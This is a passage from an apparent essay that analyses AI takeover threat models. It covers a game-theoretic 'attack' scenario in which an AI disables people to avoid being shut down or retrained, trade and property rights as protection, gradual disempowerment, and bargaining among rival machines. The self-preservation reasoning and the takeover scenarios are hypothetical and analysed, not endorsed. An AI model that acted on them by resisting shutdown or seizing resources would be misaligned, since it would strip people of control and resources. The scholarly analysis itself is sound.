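An attack here means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting down or retraining the AI. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A promise never to shut the AI down is hard to believe, because people could break it later.

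One proposal is to give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Suppose trade raises each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3,000 to 6,000, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so with these numbers each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If a machine became powerful enough to gain 7,000 from a surprise attack, even this much trade would not make peace its better choice.

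People would also need something to sell. Economists have long known that a machine that is better at everything can still gain by buying human work. Suppose a machine can make 100 batteries or service 10 racks of computers in an hour, while a person can make one battery or service two racks. The machine has ten hours and needs 20 racks serviced. If it does everything itself, it spends two hours on the racks and makes 800 batteries. If it pays people five batteries a rack, it makes 1,000, hands over 100 and keeps 900. The people work ten hours in all and get 100 batteries, instead of the ten they could have made themselves in that time.

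The deal works because of comparative advantage. The machine could make ten batteries in the time it takes to service a rack, while a person could make only half a battery in the time they take to service one. The machine could become ten times faster at both jobs and still gain from the deal, because servicing a rack would still take it as long as making ten batteries.

The example assumes that the machine is short of time, but a machine that can copy itself may be short of something else. Salib and Goldstein say that trade can last if the scarce resource is computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is energy, trade can fail, because people use energy too and the machine would need less of it to do the same work. This is a serious problem for their argument because machines that can build more chips are likely to run short of energy or land eventually, and people can't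 live without either.

We can estimate how demanding the condition is. Suppose 1,000 square metres of land can feed one person, and solar panels there would turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. At Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight, the panels would supply about 23 kilowatts, enough for 23 chips that draw a kilowatt each. Trade alone protects the person's use of that land only if their work is worth more to the machine than the work those chips could do, minus the cost of the panels and chips.

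Property rights would mainly help people who own property. A landowner could refuse to sell, or could sell and live on the money. A tenant would have to match the rent a machine was willing to pay for the same land. If the tenant could earn only 10 and the machine would pay 50, the tenant could lose the land without anyone breaking the law.

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about law. He argues that people should care more about whether machines obey a shared law than about whether they share human values. Younger workers today could take retired people's savings by force, but they don't, partly because taking them would weaken the rules that protect everyone else's property. Machines that relied on the same rules to deal with one another might leave people's property alone for the same reason.

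Law could protect people while there are many machines and none is strong enough to ignore it. It offers little protection against a single machine with a decisive strategic advantage. Even many law-abiding machines might agree on rules that leave people out, just as human law protects farmers from one another but has never treated the forest as the gorillas' property. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke treaties with their native allies once they no longer needed their help. Rules between unequal parties seem safest when the stronger side can't easily exclude the weaker side without damaging rules it also depends on.

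### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no machine tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would flow to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals.

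Disempowerment can be relative, where people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy, or absolute, where they struggle to meet their basic needs. The first can lead to the second even if nobody tries to push people aside. Suppose people direct 95% of all spending and machines 5%, and spending by people grows by 2% a year while spending by machines grows by 30%. After 20 years, people spend about half as much again as before, but their share of the total has fallen to about 13%. If both groups spend the same fraction on land, people's share of the land also falls from 95% to about 13%, and because the supply of land is fixed, they have much less of it than before.

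If people owned the machines and could direct their purchases, all of this spending would really be the owners'. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for their owners to supervise them meaningfully. They also think the owners would have reason to use their growing wealth to influence governments. If so, the outcome would depend on political choices as well as on the machines' abilities.

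*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The example above depends heavily on this assumption. If machines' spending grew no faster than people's after the first five years, people would still direct about 85% of the total. The rapid progress METR has measured makes continued growth more plausible, but a few years of fast progress can't show that it will last for 20.

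### Dominance among the machines

Whether machines would dominate people is a separate question from whether one machine would dominate the others. Two machines with different goals might have good reasons not to fight. As with the weighted coin toss between unequal rivals, both could do better by dividing the resources according to their strength than by fighting a war that destroys some of those resources.

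People often fail to reach such bargains because neither side trusts the other to keep its word. Machines might reach them more easily if they could inspect each other's programs or build a single successor that pursued both sets of goals. This is speculative, since a machine might hide part of its program, and one that expected to lose its lead might find war more attractive.

Peace between machines might not be good for people. Two machines that agreed not to fight could divide land that people were using, and neither would have a reason to give people a share unless it cared about them or needed something from them. Conflict between machines might not protect people either. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru succeeded even though Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him and Pizarro fought other Spaniards during his conquest.

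If rival machines needed allies, people could still have some bargaining power. According to Carballo, the Tlaxcaltecs used their record of service to Spain to argue for partial self-rule, which they kept for the rest of the 16th century. People could even benefit from a strict ranking among machines. If the strongest machine valued human welfare, as LeCun hoped his guard machines in effect would, its dominance could stop the others from taking people's land.
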